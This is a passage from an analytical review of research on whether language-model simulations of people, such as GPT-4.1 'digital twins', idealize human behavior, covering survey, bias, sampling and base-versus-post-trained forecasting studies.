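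Some of this weakness comes from the records rather than the model. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the study, compares the twins with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method. XGBoost used the same records but could also learn from other participants' answers to the new question. Even with 650 such answers, the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. A person's past answers are apparently weak predictors of what they will say on these topics.

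The twins' answers were also closer to GPT-4.1's usual answers than to those of the people they copied. On average, a twin's answer was 17.5% of the scale away from the answer GPT-4.1 gave without a personal record, and 25.2% away from the real person's. The twins varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. If GPT-4.1 idealizes people by default, a personal record would therefore remove only part of the error. Peng and colleagues call the model without a record the "base LLM", but GPT-4.1 is a post-trained model, so this comparison cannot show which stage of training produced the error.

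The twins' group averages also differed from the human averages, by 0.35 of the human standard deviation on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten people would give a similarly accurate average. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 3 Pro did not significantly improve the twins. But none of these measures shows the direction of the error, so the evidence that the twins idealize people comes from the individual sub-studies.

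### Trust, taxes and other good causes

Twins were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and their answers indicated more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. In a sub-study on job preferences, they gave more weight to sustainability and work-life balance and less to a firm's prestige. Real participants disapproved of political donors who gave to both parties, especially when the motive seemed selfish. Twins rated the same donors less harshly and sometimes favorably.

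The answer about healthcare comes closest to a prosocial choice, since it endorses a personal sacrifice to help others, but respondents gave up nothing by choosing it. Twins also agreed more than people did that "people should take care of themselves", which hardly suggests greater generosity. Peng and colleagues group this last result with the trust and tax results as "pro-human", so that category includes opposite views about helping others.

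The twins' answers may also reflect political leanings more than kindness. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the dataset, reports that richer descriptions of people make simulated answers more progressive. That could explain the twins' support for healthcare taxes and government regulation of hidden fees, but it explains their trust in other people less well.

The twins closely matched the average human judgment of whether fees and surcharges are fair, and of whether it is fair for companies to target advertising at particular demographic groups, so they did not idealize people on every social question.

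These mixed results matter because Peng and colleagues looked for distortions after collecting the data. They had preregistered 31 comparisons between twins and people, but not the claim that twins would be more prosocial or more rational. They chose which examples to highlight, so the pattern needs a test on new data. The outcomes are also mostly opinions. According to the preprint's supplement, 142 of the 164 outcomes used rating scales, 36 concerned prosocial topics and only 10 tested rational decision-making.

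Comparing twins with survey answers may understate how much the twins idealize behavior, because people often describe themselves as more generous or responsible than they are. If a twin's answers are even more favorable than the person's own, they differ more from the person's actual behavior than from the survey answers.

#### Reminding people to be accurate

In 2021 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that people share fewer false political headlines, relative to true ones, after being prompted to think about accuracy. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with entertainment news in a sub-study on misinformation. The 1,003 participants and their digital twins rated how likely they were to share 16 headlines, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely). Some first judged the accuracy of two unrelated headlines.

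The averages below follow from the study's regression.

| Respondents | Accuracy question first? | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 2.82 | 2.79 | −0.03 |
| People | Yes | 2.78 | 2.80 | +0.02 |
| Twins | No | 3.14 | 3.12 | −0.02 |
| Twins | Yes | 2.79 | 3.39 | +0.60 |

Without the accuracy question, neither people nor twins preferred to share true headlines. The question barely changed people's answers, but it made twins share more true headlines and fewer false ones. A different prompt, about whether it is important to share only accurate content, shifted people's willingness to share both kinds of headline by about 0.3 points. The difference between true and false headlines barely changed among people but grew by 0.44 points among twins.

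GPT-4 similarly overestimated, by a wide margin, how much people would give in the dictator game after reading about a social norm. In both cases, the model treated a reminder of good conduct as a strong influence on behavior. But the twins' responsible behavior is also what published research on accuracy prompts would predict, so this experiment can't show whether they idealized people or reproduced a known finding.

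### Knowledge and irrelevant options

The twins answered factual questions about fees and surcharges far more accurately than people did, and their answers showed more awareness of how recommendation algorithms work. They were also more likely to claim that they chose what to watch or read with future recommendations in mind. In a sub-study on reasoning with numbers, they picked the textbook answer much more often than people did. GPT-4.1 had each person's results on a range of cognitive tests, but it still gave answers the person probably wouldn't have known.

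Peng and colleagues also tested two ways in which an extra option can change people's choices. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two laptops:

- laptop A costs $600 and runs for 8 hours
- laptop B costs $900 and runs for 14 hours

Now the shop adds laptop C, which costs $950 and runs for 13 hours. It is worse than B in both respects, so nobody should want it. Yet C tends to make B more popular by making B look good in comparison, which is called the attraction effect.

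The compromise effect occurs when the added option is extreme instead of inferior. If the shop adds a $1,400 laptop that runs for 20 hours, B becomes the middle choice, and some shoppers who would have bought A now buy B. A shopper with fixed preferences between A and B would not switch in either case.

According to the supplement, the people in the study showed the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. The article reports that their digital twins showed neither, and treats both results as evidence that the twins are too rational. But the twins matched the people on the compromise effect, so only the attraction result shows that they were more rational than the people they copied.

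### Defaults and what the model has read

People often stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's well-known 2003 study of this default effect found that people are more likely to be organ donors when they must opt out than when they must opt in. Where switching is easy, a rational chooser's decision should not depend on the default.

Peng and colleagues tested defaults for organ donation and for a green energy plan.

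| Decision | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | No default effect | Strong default effect |
| Green energy | Default effect | No default effect |

Twins were wrong both times. They were more rational than people about green energy and less rational about organ donation. A general tendency toward rational answers can't explain the organ donation result. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned about the famous experiment from its training data, and so reproduced the published effect even though the participants in their own study did not show it.

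If this is right, a model may imitate a human bias in experiments it recognizes but miss the same bias elsewhere. Success on famous experiments would then be poor evidence that a model understands people. Earlier tests of digital twins relied heavily on such experiments.

However, that conclusion rests on only two decisions. In the journal article, Peng and colleagues describe the green energy setup as unpublished, but the preprint cites a 2008 paper on green defaults. GPT-4.1 could have encountered the general idea, so the real contrast may be between a very famous finding and a less famous one. The two decisions also differ in subject matter. If nearly all twins chose green energy because it seemed responsible, the default could have changed few choices. The missing effect would then come from too much public spirit rather than too much rationality.

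### Classic biases that twins still missed

The results of Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, are also hard to explain by recall. They built twins from the same dataset with six other models and tested them on classic experiments that textbooks have described for decades. The twins did not do well, as they should have if reading about a bias were enough to reproduce it.

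Zhang and Ma counted how many of 16 effects found in the human sample also appeared among the twins.

| Model | Human effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 |

Many of the twins' failures to match people were in the direction of the correct answer. One task tested for probability matching, which means guessing each outcome about as often as it occurs. If a card is red 70% of the time and black 30% of the time, a player who always guesses red is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess red on about 70% of the cards, which is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. In the human sample, 30% chose the better strategy, while the twins chose it every time, with every model.

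Another task tested omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. In its scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine. Zhang and Ma give refusal rates for the twins of five models, ranging from 0.2% to 9.4%.

The twins' factual knowledge interfered with a third experiment, which tested anchoring. People's estimates of an unfamiliar quantity usually move toward a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one. Asked how many countries Africa has, twins based on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. Because they could give the answer without estimating it, the question could not test whether an anchor would shift their estimates.

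These results suggest that what a model recalls depends on whether the question has a correct answer. A model's training data usually contain both the correct answer to a famous problem and a description of the mistake people make. The organ donation question has no correct answer, so a model can recall only the finding that defaults matter. The questions about African countries and guessing cards do have correct answers, and the models mostly gave them. This explanation fits the examples, but neither study tested it, and the two used different models.

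It also leaves the differences between models unexplained. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced more than twice as many effects as Gemma 4, though both came out in 2026. Zhang and Ma's results therefore don't show whether idealization will disappear as models improve.

#### Experiments the models could not have read

Researchers can limit recall by testing models on experiments that became public after the models' training data ended. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, using public goods games, three-way bargaining and a game about requesting money. The choices in these games had real payoffs, unlike most of the outcomes in the twin study.

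One model read the records of earlier participants and scored each participant from 0 to 10 on features drawn from the research literature. A second model then used these profiles to simulate new players under different rules. Profiles with a single well-chosen feature predicted the distribution of human outcomes better than no profile or a general-purpose description of a person. Adding more features did not clearly improve the predictions.

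This may help explain why giving the twins 500 answers improved them so little, since most of those answers are irrelevant to any particular new question. Relevance was also limited in the games, where a profile from one kind of game sometimes made predictions for another kind worse. But Na and colleagues compared whole populations, so their results don't show that a short profile would reproduce a specific individual.

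*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) also tested whether more detail helps, comparing ten models under four designs that ranged from no description to a rich backstory. The design made a large difference, but agreement with human findings did not rise steadily with the amount of detail, and larger models did not reliably do better.

### Forecasting effects instead of levels

Language models have been much more successful at predicting how an experiment will change people's answers. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, which together measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in each condition, then subtracted one condition's average from another's to get the predicted effect.

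The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. Accuracy remained high for studies that were still unpublished and unposted when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall of the specific results can't explain the success. GPT-4 could still have learned from older studies of similar questions.

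This is compatible with the twins' average correlation of 0.20 because the two numbers measure different abilities. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether a model can predict which treatments have larger effects on a population, while the twin study tested whether it can predict which people give higher answers to a question. A model could correctly predict that a message about costs will reduce support for a policy without being able to predict which individuals support it.

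A forecast of an effect can also be right when both of the averages behind it are wrong. Let y_C and y_T be people's average answers in the control and treatment conditions, and let e_C and e_T be the model's signed errors. The predicted effect is

(y_T + e_T) − (y_C + e_C) = (y_T − y_C) + (e_T − e_C)

If the model overestimates generosity by 12 points in both conditions, the errors cancel in the difference between them. The correlation can stay high even when the errors don't cancel, as three invented experiments show.

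| Experiment | People, control → treatment | Real effect | Model, control → treatment | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% → 42% | +2 | 55% → 59% | +4 |
| 2 | 50% → 55% | +5 | 65% → 75% | +10 |
| 3 | 30% → 38% | +8 | 45% → 61% | +16 |

The model overestimates every control condition by 15 points and doubles every effect, yet its predicted effects correlate perfectly with the real ones. Ashokkumar and colleagues found a milder version of the second problem in GPT-4, which ranked effects well but systematically overestimated their size.

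Forecasts also get worse when the experiments are harder to tell apart or more complex. In a second collection of 15 megastudies, testing 606 effects in total, correlations were lower, though still similar to what pooled expert forecasts achieved. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is a difference between two effects, as when a message persuades young people more than old people, so a model has to predict both effects accurately enough to get the difference right.

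Idealization doesn't always cancel out when treatment and control groups are compared, because a treatment can change how much the model idealizes people. In the dictator games on social norms, for example, GPT-4 predicted a large rise in giving that did not occur. Similarly, the accuracy question changed the twins' answers about sharing news but hardly changed people's. Forecasts of effects may therefore be least reliable for interventions that appeal to people's sense of what they should do.

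## Testing whether models drift from the average toward the ideal

One possible reason language models idealize people is the text they learn from. People write about conduct they approve of, explain correct solutions and publish findings that seem worth knowing. They have less reason to record what they did on an ordinary day. A model trained on so much text about fairness and expected value could learn to predict that most people share fairly, or that they compare expected values before they gamble.

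Text could make people look better than they are in some respects and worse in others. News reports and online complaints focus on bad behavior, and people rarely write about ordinary good behavior, such as paying for parking. Psychology papers describe people's mistakes in detail.

Post-training is the other candidate. The two explanations make different predictions about a base model and its post-trained version:

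| Cause of the idealization | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Idealizes people | Idealizes them about as much |
| Post-training alone | No consistent error toward the ideal | Idealizes people |
| Both | Idealizes people | Idealizes them more |

The comparison works only if the base model usually interprets the question correctly. Otherwise, its answers will be scattered, which can hide an error that post-training then makes visible.

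### An average, an ideal and a sample

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, looked for a drift toward the ideal within a model's own answers. In separate conversations, they asked a model for the average of some quantity, for its ideal value, and for a single number with no further guidance, which they call a sample. They define the shift as

α = (average − sample) × sign(average − ideal)

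The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal.

For example, GPT-4 put the average time a person spends watching television at 3.36 hours a day and the ideal at 1.85 hours. Its samples averaged 3.25 hours, so

α = (3.36 − 3.25) × (+1) = +0.11 hours

The distance from the average to the ideal is 1.51 hours, so the sample moved about 7% of the way. In an earlier study with people, the average was 3.38 hours, the ideal 1.63 and the sample 2.87, so the sample moved 29% of the way.

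An early test used 36 everyday quantities from that human study. GPT-4's samples fell on the ideal side of the average for 24 of them, but many of the samples made no sense as answers.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Sample | Shift toward the ideal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Minutes on social media in a day | 144.1 | 30 | 3.05 | Yes |
| Students cheating on an exam (%) | 67.3 | 0 | 3.35 | Yes |
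| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | No |
| Computer crashes in a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.8 | No |

Of the 36 samples, 28 lie between 2 and 5, regardless of the scale. At temperature zero, where a model gives its most likely answer, all 40 quantities in a similar table had samples between 2 and 4. The prompt was only a phrase in capital letters, copied from the human study. GPT-4 seems to have treated it as a request for a small number.

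A program that answered 3 to every question would have been on the ideal side of the average for 26 of the 36 quantities, two more than GPT-4. Most of the averages are above 3, and for most of those quantities less is better. GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for 19 quantities, including lies, parking tickets and swearing. If the ideal is zero, any number below the average counts as a shift toward it.

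A stricter test would require the sample to lie between the average and the ideal. Only 16 of GPT-4's samples do, and for 13 of those the ideal is zero, which a sample cannot overshoot.

The same fault also undermines the paper's conclusion that GPT-4 and people have different ideals. Sivaprasad and colleagues inferred this from a correlation of −0.02 between the size of GPT-4's shifts and the size of people's. But GPT-4's samples hardly depended on the question, so the correlation could have been close to zero even if its ideals had matched people's exactly.

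### A larger test with ordinary questions

Sivaprasad and colleagues expanded the test before publishing the paper under a new title, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). The test now covers 15 models, including Claude, Mistral and several versions of Llama, and 500 quantities in ten domains. The sample prompt is an ordinary question, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. The old table remains in an appendix.

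GPT-4 failed to answer for 10 quantities and gave the same average and ideal for another 46. For the remaining 444, its samples fell on the ideal side of the average 304 times, or 68%. Chance can't plausibly explain a result that far from 50%. The new wording probably removes most of the answers near 3.

However, the test still depends on an unbiased sample being equally likely to fall on either side of the average. Suppose eight out of ten drivers get one parking ticket a year and the other two get six each. The average is two tickets, but eight drivers are below it. A model that described a typical driver would answer one, and because the ideal is zero, this accurate answer would count as drift toward the ideal. For many bad habits, a minority of people probably accounts for much of the total in the same way.

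Quantities such as exercise or reading would provide a fairer test. The ideal amount is usually above the average, and a few enthusiasts pull the average above what the typical person does. Skew alone would therefore tend to put a sample below the average, so it wouldn't explain a sample that moved above the average toward the ideal.

The paper's medical example has a different weakness, which is that some of the shifts may come from rounding. GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 groups of symptoms, and its estimate fell on the ideal side of its own average 26 times. Sivaprasad and colleagues warn that such a model could discharge patients too early. But most of the averages end in a half, as if GPT-4 had given the midpoint of a range, while many of the estimates are whole numbers. In several cases the entire shift is from 12.5 weeks to 12. Other shifts are clearer. For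 one set of bowel symptoms, the average was 3.7 weeks, the ideal 2.2 and the estimate 2.5.

A small informal replication on a personal website, *Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling* (2026), found a shift toward the ideal for only 11 of 25 quantities with GPT-4o mini. It also compared the answers for 24 quantities with outside statistics. In 10 cases the model's sample was closer to the real figure than its stated average was, in 8 it was further away, and in 6 there was no difference. These are too few quantities to settle much, but the results illustrate why α alone does not measure error, because α compares a model's sample with the model's own average, which may be wrong.

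### An invented hobby

The best evidence in the paper comes from an experiment about an invented hobby called "glubbing." Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of the hours that 100 people spent on it, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each number came with a grade from A+ to D−. In one version, doctors recommended glubbing and high numbers got the best grades. In another, doctors warned against too much of it and low numbers got the best grades. In a neutral version, numbers near 45 got the best grades.

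The researchers ran each version 100 times, asking GPT-4 either for the average or for a sample.

| Hours with the best grades | Average GPT-4 reported | Mean of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Near 45 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

This design avoids the earlier problems because the distribution is symmetrical, so skew can't explain the shift, and the samples are on the right scale. The samples did not move significantly when the researchers left out the grades or assigned them at random. Ten other made-up words gave similar results, as did lists with means of up to 845. When the researchers gave the best grade to a different number, the samples moved toward that number.

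The shift was much larger when low numbers were good (8.5 hours) than when high numbers were good (1.8 hours), possibly because the warning of "serious health risks" was more forceful than the recommendation.

Instructions to be accurate didn't remove the shift. With an instruction to make sure the sample followed the distribution, GPT-4's means were 42.9 and 47.8. With a warning not to pick numbers lower than the likely ones, its mean was still only 40.4.

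Two other models only partly fit the theory. Mistral 7B and Mixtral moved to about 54 when high numbers were good, a much larger rise than GPT-4's. But when low numbers were good, they also moved slightly upward, to 46.1 and 46.9, although the theory predicts a fall. The paper marks this second rise as statistically significant for Mixtral.

#### What the samples reveal

GPT-4 could state the average correctly and still choose numbers closer to what the prompt described as good. Giving a model better information about people may therefore not correct its simulations of them. Asking for the average or the whole distribution may work better, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in economic games.

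The experiment can't explain GPT-4's forecasts in the dictator game, though, because those forecasts described a whole distribution, and that distribution was too generous.

GPT-4 may also have treated the grades as a hint. The prompt included medical advice and graded examples, followed by a request for a number to "represent" glubbing hours, which a person could reasonably read as a request for a sensible amount. In the informal replication, adding an instruction to ignore the grades almost eliminated the shift in GPT-4o mini's answers, although Sivaprasad and colleagues' own instructions had worked less well with GPT-4.

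Many models are also poor at drawing random samples in general. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this weakness to post-training and finds it in the scores a model gives to possible next words. The glubbing results fit this description. With neutral grades, the samples from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B each had a standard deviation of about 6, compared with 15 for the original list. These models were choosing a representative number more than drawing a random one. Poor sampling explains why the answers cluster, but not why the cluster moves with the grades.

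The experiment also can't show where the tendency came from. GPT-4 had no text about glubbing to learn from, so it must have applied a general habit, which it could have learned from human writing or from post-training that rewarded healthy advice.

### What comes to people's minds

People show a similar shift. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked 100 people to judge either the average or the ideal of everyday quantities. Another 100 people entered the first number that came to mind, preferably within five seconds. The mean of these first numbers was on the ideal side of the average for 29 of the 40 quantities, including 26 where it fell between the average and the ideal. Unlike GPT-4's samples, people's answers followed the scale of the question. For example, their mean for daily calories was 1,859.

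Bear and colleagues then invented a hobby called "flubbing", which Sivaprasad and colleagues later adapted. They showed 400 people how many minutes 100 others had spent flubbing, one amount at a time, along with health grades.

| Amounts with the best grades | People's estimate of the average | First number that came to mind |
|---|---|---|
| High | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Low | 40.8 | 33.8 |

The grades changed people's first thoughts by 27 minutes and GPT-4's samples by about 10 hours, on a similar scale. The grades also changed people's estimates of the average by 9 minutes, although both groups had seen the same amounts. GPT-4's reported averages didn't change, but it had the whole list in its prompt, while people had to rely on memory.

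To explain the pattern, Bear and colleagues compared two ways of combining how common an amount is with how good it is. Multiplying them fitted the answers better than adding them:

P(x comes to mind) ∝ frequency of x × goodness of x

Suppose 25% of people flub for 20 minutes, 50% for 45 and 25% for 70, and these amounts have goodness values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying each share by its goodness value gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.025. Dividing these by their total gives probabilities of about 48%, 48% and 5% that each amount comes to mind first. The amount that comes to mind first therefore averages about 34 minutes, while the true average is 45. Seventy minutes is as common as 20 but comes to mind first only a tenth as often.

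A control experiment with 101 people tested whether any extra information would have the same effect. Some saw descriptions of how healthy each amount of flubbing was, while others saw the altitude at which people had flubbed for that long. First thoughts averaged 34.6 minutes with the health information and 41.2 with the altitudes, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Sivaprasad and colleagues summarize a later version with 1,200 participants, in which an ideal near the middle of the range produced no shift.

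The effect has limits in humans. In *The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind”* (2025), ideals influenced first thoughts at every age in a positive-focus condition, but at no age in a negative-focus one. Even in the positive-focus condition, ideals affected predictions of a random sample only among 6- and 7-year-olds. Older participants could evidently set the ideal aside when predicting, but GPT-4 did not do so in the glubbing test, even when the prompt told it to follow the distribution.

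#### How this could enter the text

Bear and Knobe (2016), in *Normality*, argue that people's idea of what is normal combines the descriptive and the moral. When people judge a normal amount of television, their answer falls between what they consider average and what they consider ideal. This suggests a more specific version of the text explanation. A writer who calls something normal may believe they are only describing it, so even text without explicit advice could teach a model that people are slightly better than they are.

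Sivaprasad and colleagues found the same mixture in how GPT-4 rates typical examples. They had it rate 48 descriptions, six for each of eight concepts such as a dog, a hospital or a high-school teacher. One described a teacher who captivates her students, grades remarkably fast and gets them into good colleges. On a scale from 0 to 7, GPT-4 rated her 1 as an average teacher, 7 as an ideal one and 6.5 as a prototypical one. In 39 of 46 cases, its combined rating of how well a description represented the concept was on the ideal side of the average.

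However, the resemblance to people isn't evidence that the drift comes from training text rather than post-training. The raters who judge a model's answers are people too, and they may prefer descriptions that make normal behavior sound a little better than it is.

### Base models and their chat versions

The expanded test includes five Llama models in both base and post-trained form, so it is directly relevant to the three hypotheses. The table shows how often the samples fell on the ideal side of the average.

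| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

Four of the five base models were significantly above 50%, and the smallest fell just short of significance. The share rose after post-training in every pair, from an average of 62% to 69%, so about two thirds of the final excess over 50% was present in the base models. This matches the third hypothesis, that text and post-training both contribute. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the shift seems to come from pretraining and that post-training strengthens it.

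The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Skewed quantities would push the share above 50% even for models that don't drift toward the ideal, including base models. The rise after post-training is harder to attribute to skew, since both versions answered the same questions, but the base models may have misread some of them, which would pull their share toward 50%. In the original table, Claude, Mixtral and Mistral 7B have the same percentages as three of the Llama models and almost identical significance levels, so the table may also contain a copying error.

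The glubbing test avoids the skew, so it would be a better way to compare models before and after post-training. Its results include Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B, which the paper uses elsewhere as names for base models. When low numbers were good, their samples averaged 36.8 and 35.4, about the same as GPT-4's. Their samples were also spread about as widely as the original list, which would be unusual for post-trained models. If these were base models, the shift can occur without post-training. The paper doesn't list results for their chat versions, so we can't tell whether post-training strengthens the shift.

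In the limitations section of *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), Sivaprasad and colleagues describe the origin of the ideals as under-explored. On the project page, they say they have separated pretraining from post-training "only coarsely so far".

A more direct test of the text explanation would compare how often people do something with how often text describes them doing it, then check whether a base model's errors follow the difference. Sivaprasad and colleagues did not examine the training text. Their samples also can't show whether a base model expects too much generosity. To test that, researchers would have to ask the model to forecast giving in the dictator game and measure its signed error against real gifts. Teo comes closer by comparing base and post-trained Qwen models in the public goods game, but those models were playing, not predicting. Shapira and colleagues compared 120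 pairs of base and post-trained models against human decisions rather than the models' own averages.

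## Comparing 120 models before and after post-training

Shapira and colleagues compared base models' predictions of decisions real people had made with those of their post-trained versions. They collected 120 pairs from 23 model families. The same developer released both models in each pair, so the two differ mainly in post-training. Every model forecast 10,050 decisions from four kinds of repeated game.

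| Game | What the person decided | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of money that loses value each round | 1,788 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy a product after reading the seller's message | 3,180 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or deal with someone else | 1,182 |
| Repeated matrix games | Which of two moves to make, over ten rounds | 3,900 |

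In bargaining, two players take turns proposing a split. Suppose they divide $100 and each round of delay costs both of them 10% of its value. If the game has no time limit and both players know these costs, the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 solution gives the first proposer

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.1 / 0.19 = 53%

and the other player accepts the remaining 47% at once. A second round therefore happens only if somebody has already departed from the equilibrium.

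In the persuasion game, the seller knows whether the product is good but profits from every sale. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller's message in a single round, but over 20 rounds can learn whether the seller tends to tell the truth. The matrix games were the prisoner's dilemma and the "battle of the sexes", in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one.

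### How the models made their forecasts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Shapira and colleagues calculated forecasts from these probabilities instead of asking the models to write forecasts out. They gave each model the rules, the person's role and the game so far, and ended the prompt just before the decision. They then took the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescaled them to add up to 1. If "accept" had a probability of 54% and "reject" 36%, the forecast was 0.54 / 0.90, or a 60% chance of acceptance.

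This prompt puts the model in the player's position, so it reads more like an instruction to play than a request to predict. But the wording made little difference. When the researchers instead asked the models to predict what a participant had decided, the base model won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

A model won a comparison if its forecasts had the higher Pearson correlation with what people did. Shapira and colleagues filtered out comparisons that would reveal little. They excluded a pair from a game if either model assigned, on average, less than 80% of its probability to the permitted answers. The post-trained version of Gemma 3 27B, for instance, assigned those answers almost no probability in the persuasion game. They also excluded a pair if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. The two filters removed 245 of the 480 possible comparisons.

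| Game | Base–post-trained wins, with filters | Without filters |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75–4 | 100–20 |
| Persuasion | 32–4 | 87–33 |
| Negotiation | 25–1 | 94–26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81–13 | 99–21 |
| Total | 213–22 | 380–100 |

The base models won clearly with or without the filters, but the filters raised their advantage from about 4 to 1 to almost 10 to 1. The 235 comparisons are not fully independent, because all the models forecast the same decisions and many share training data or methods. Qwen models account for 97 of the comparisons, but without them the base models win by an even larger ratio, 131 to 7.

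Base models still won when both models in a comparison received the same prompt format. In the main test, where the ratio was 10 to 1, only the post-trained models received the special markers that normally separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when neither model received these markers and 5.3 to 1 when both did, although the base models had never trained on that format. The difference in format may therefore explain part of the 10-to-1 ratio, but not why base models won more often.

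Winning did not require an accurate forecast. These are some of the correlations in bargaining:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.33 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Yi 6B | 0.31 | 0.37 |

No model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.5 with people's choices in this game. Even perfect probability forecasts can't correlate perfectly with single yes-or-no choices, but the base models probably missed a good deal that was predictable. Post-trained Llama 3 70B did worse, tending to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused than when they accepted.

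### Where the post-trained models won

The result reversed for games that people played only once. Shapira and colleagues tested the models on 2,416 such matrix games, with about 93,000 human decisions in total. Post-trained models predicted the decisions better in 57 comparisons, and base models did in 14. Post-trained models led in all 12 types of game, from the prisoner's dilemma to games where both players do best by cooperating.

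They also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent. Many people had faced each problem in both datasets, so the researchers compared each forecast with the share of people who chose a given option.

A similar change occurred within the repeated games:

| Game | Base–post-trained wins, round one | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiation | 33–39 | 56–1 |
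| Persuasion | 23–30 | 31–8 |

Only the first-round lead in bargaining is statistically significant. The other two leads could easily be due to chance. Everyone faces the same situation in the first round of a matrix game, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation for that round. Post-trained models led by 20 to 12 in the first three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, but that lead could also be due to chance.

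Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely people follow game theory. Textbooks discuss one-shot games at length, and people who play them have no chance to build a reputation or take revenge. Their choices had a 0.62 correlation with the Nash equilibrium, so a model that leans toward the textbook answer should forecast them fairly well. After several rounds of a repeated game, people respond to what the other player has done, and a model that predicts approved or textbook behavior will miss this.

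The reversals are also the main evidence against the simpler explanation that post-training damages a model's knowledge in general. If it did, post-trained models should predict people's behavior less accurately everywhere. But they did better on two large sets of decisions, so they must have kept or gained some relevant ability.

#### How firm the reversals are

Post-training may have helped the models understand the question better instead of giving them a more normative view of people. On the lotteries, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.19 to 0.67 after post-training. Its base version probably did not understand many of the problems. For Qwen 2 72B, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.72 after post-training.

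The Qwen family goes against the overall result. Among the Qwen pairs that pass the filters in the paper's list of correlations, the base model has the higher correlation in 19 and the post-trained model in 7, with three tied after rounding. Across all families, in nearly all the pairs where the base model's correlation was already at least 0.7, post-training left it unchanged or lowered it. Shapira and colleagues mention that following instructions helps with lotteries.

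The main result for the one-shot games conflicts with the paper's appendix, which lists correlations close to zero for every model on these games, with none above about 0.16. The filter of 0.3 should therefore have removed every pair, but the main result counts 71. The appendix may contain the wrong column or come from a different calculation. Until someone resolves the conflict, the result of 57 to 14 deserves less confidence than the results for the repeated games.

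Bargaining and negotiation games continue past round one only if someone refuses the first offer, so the later rounds leave out everyone who accepted immediately. Part of the change in results after round one could come from this selection rather than from the history itself. Persuasion games avoid the problem because they always last 20 rounds, but their first-round result was too close to show a reversal.

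In persuasion and the matrix games, the history also includes the person's own earlier choices. A base model may do well there by continuing a pattern, without understanding reputation or revenge. Shapira and colleagues do not compare the models with a simple rule such as repeating the person's last move. Continuing a pattern is a weaker explanation for bargaining, where every earlier decision by the person was a refusal.

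### The same comparison across psychology

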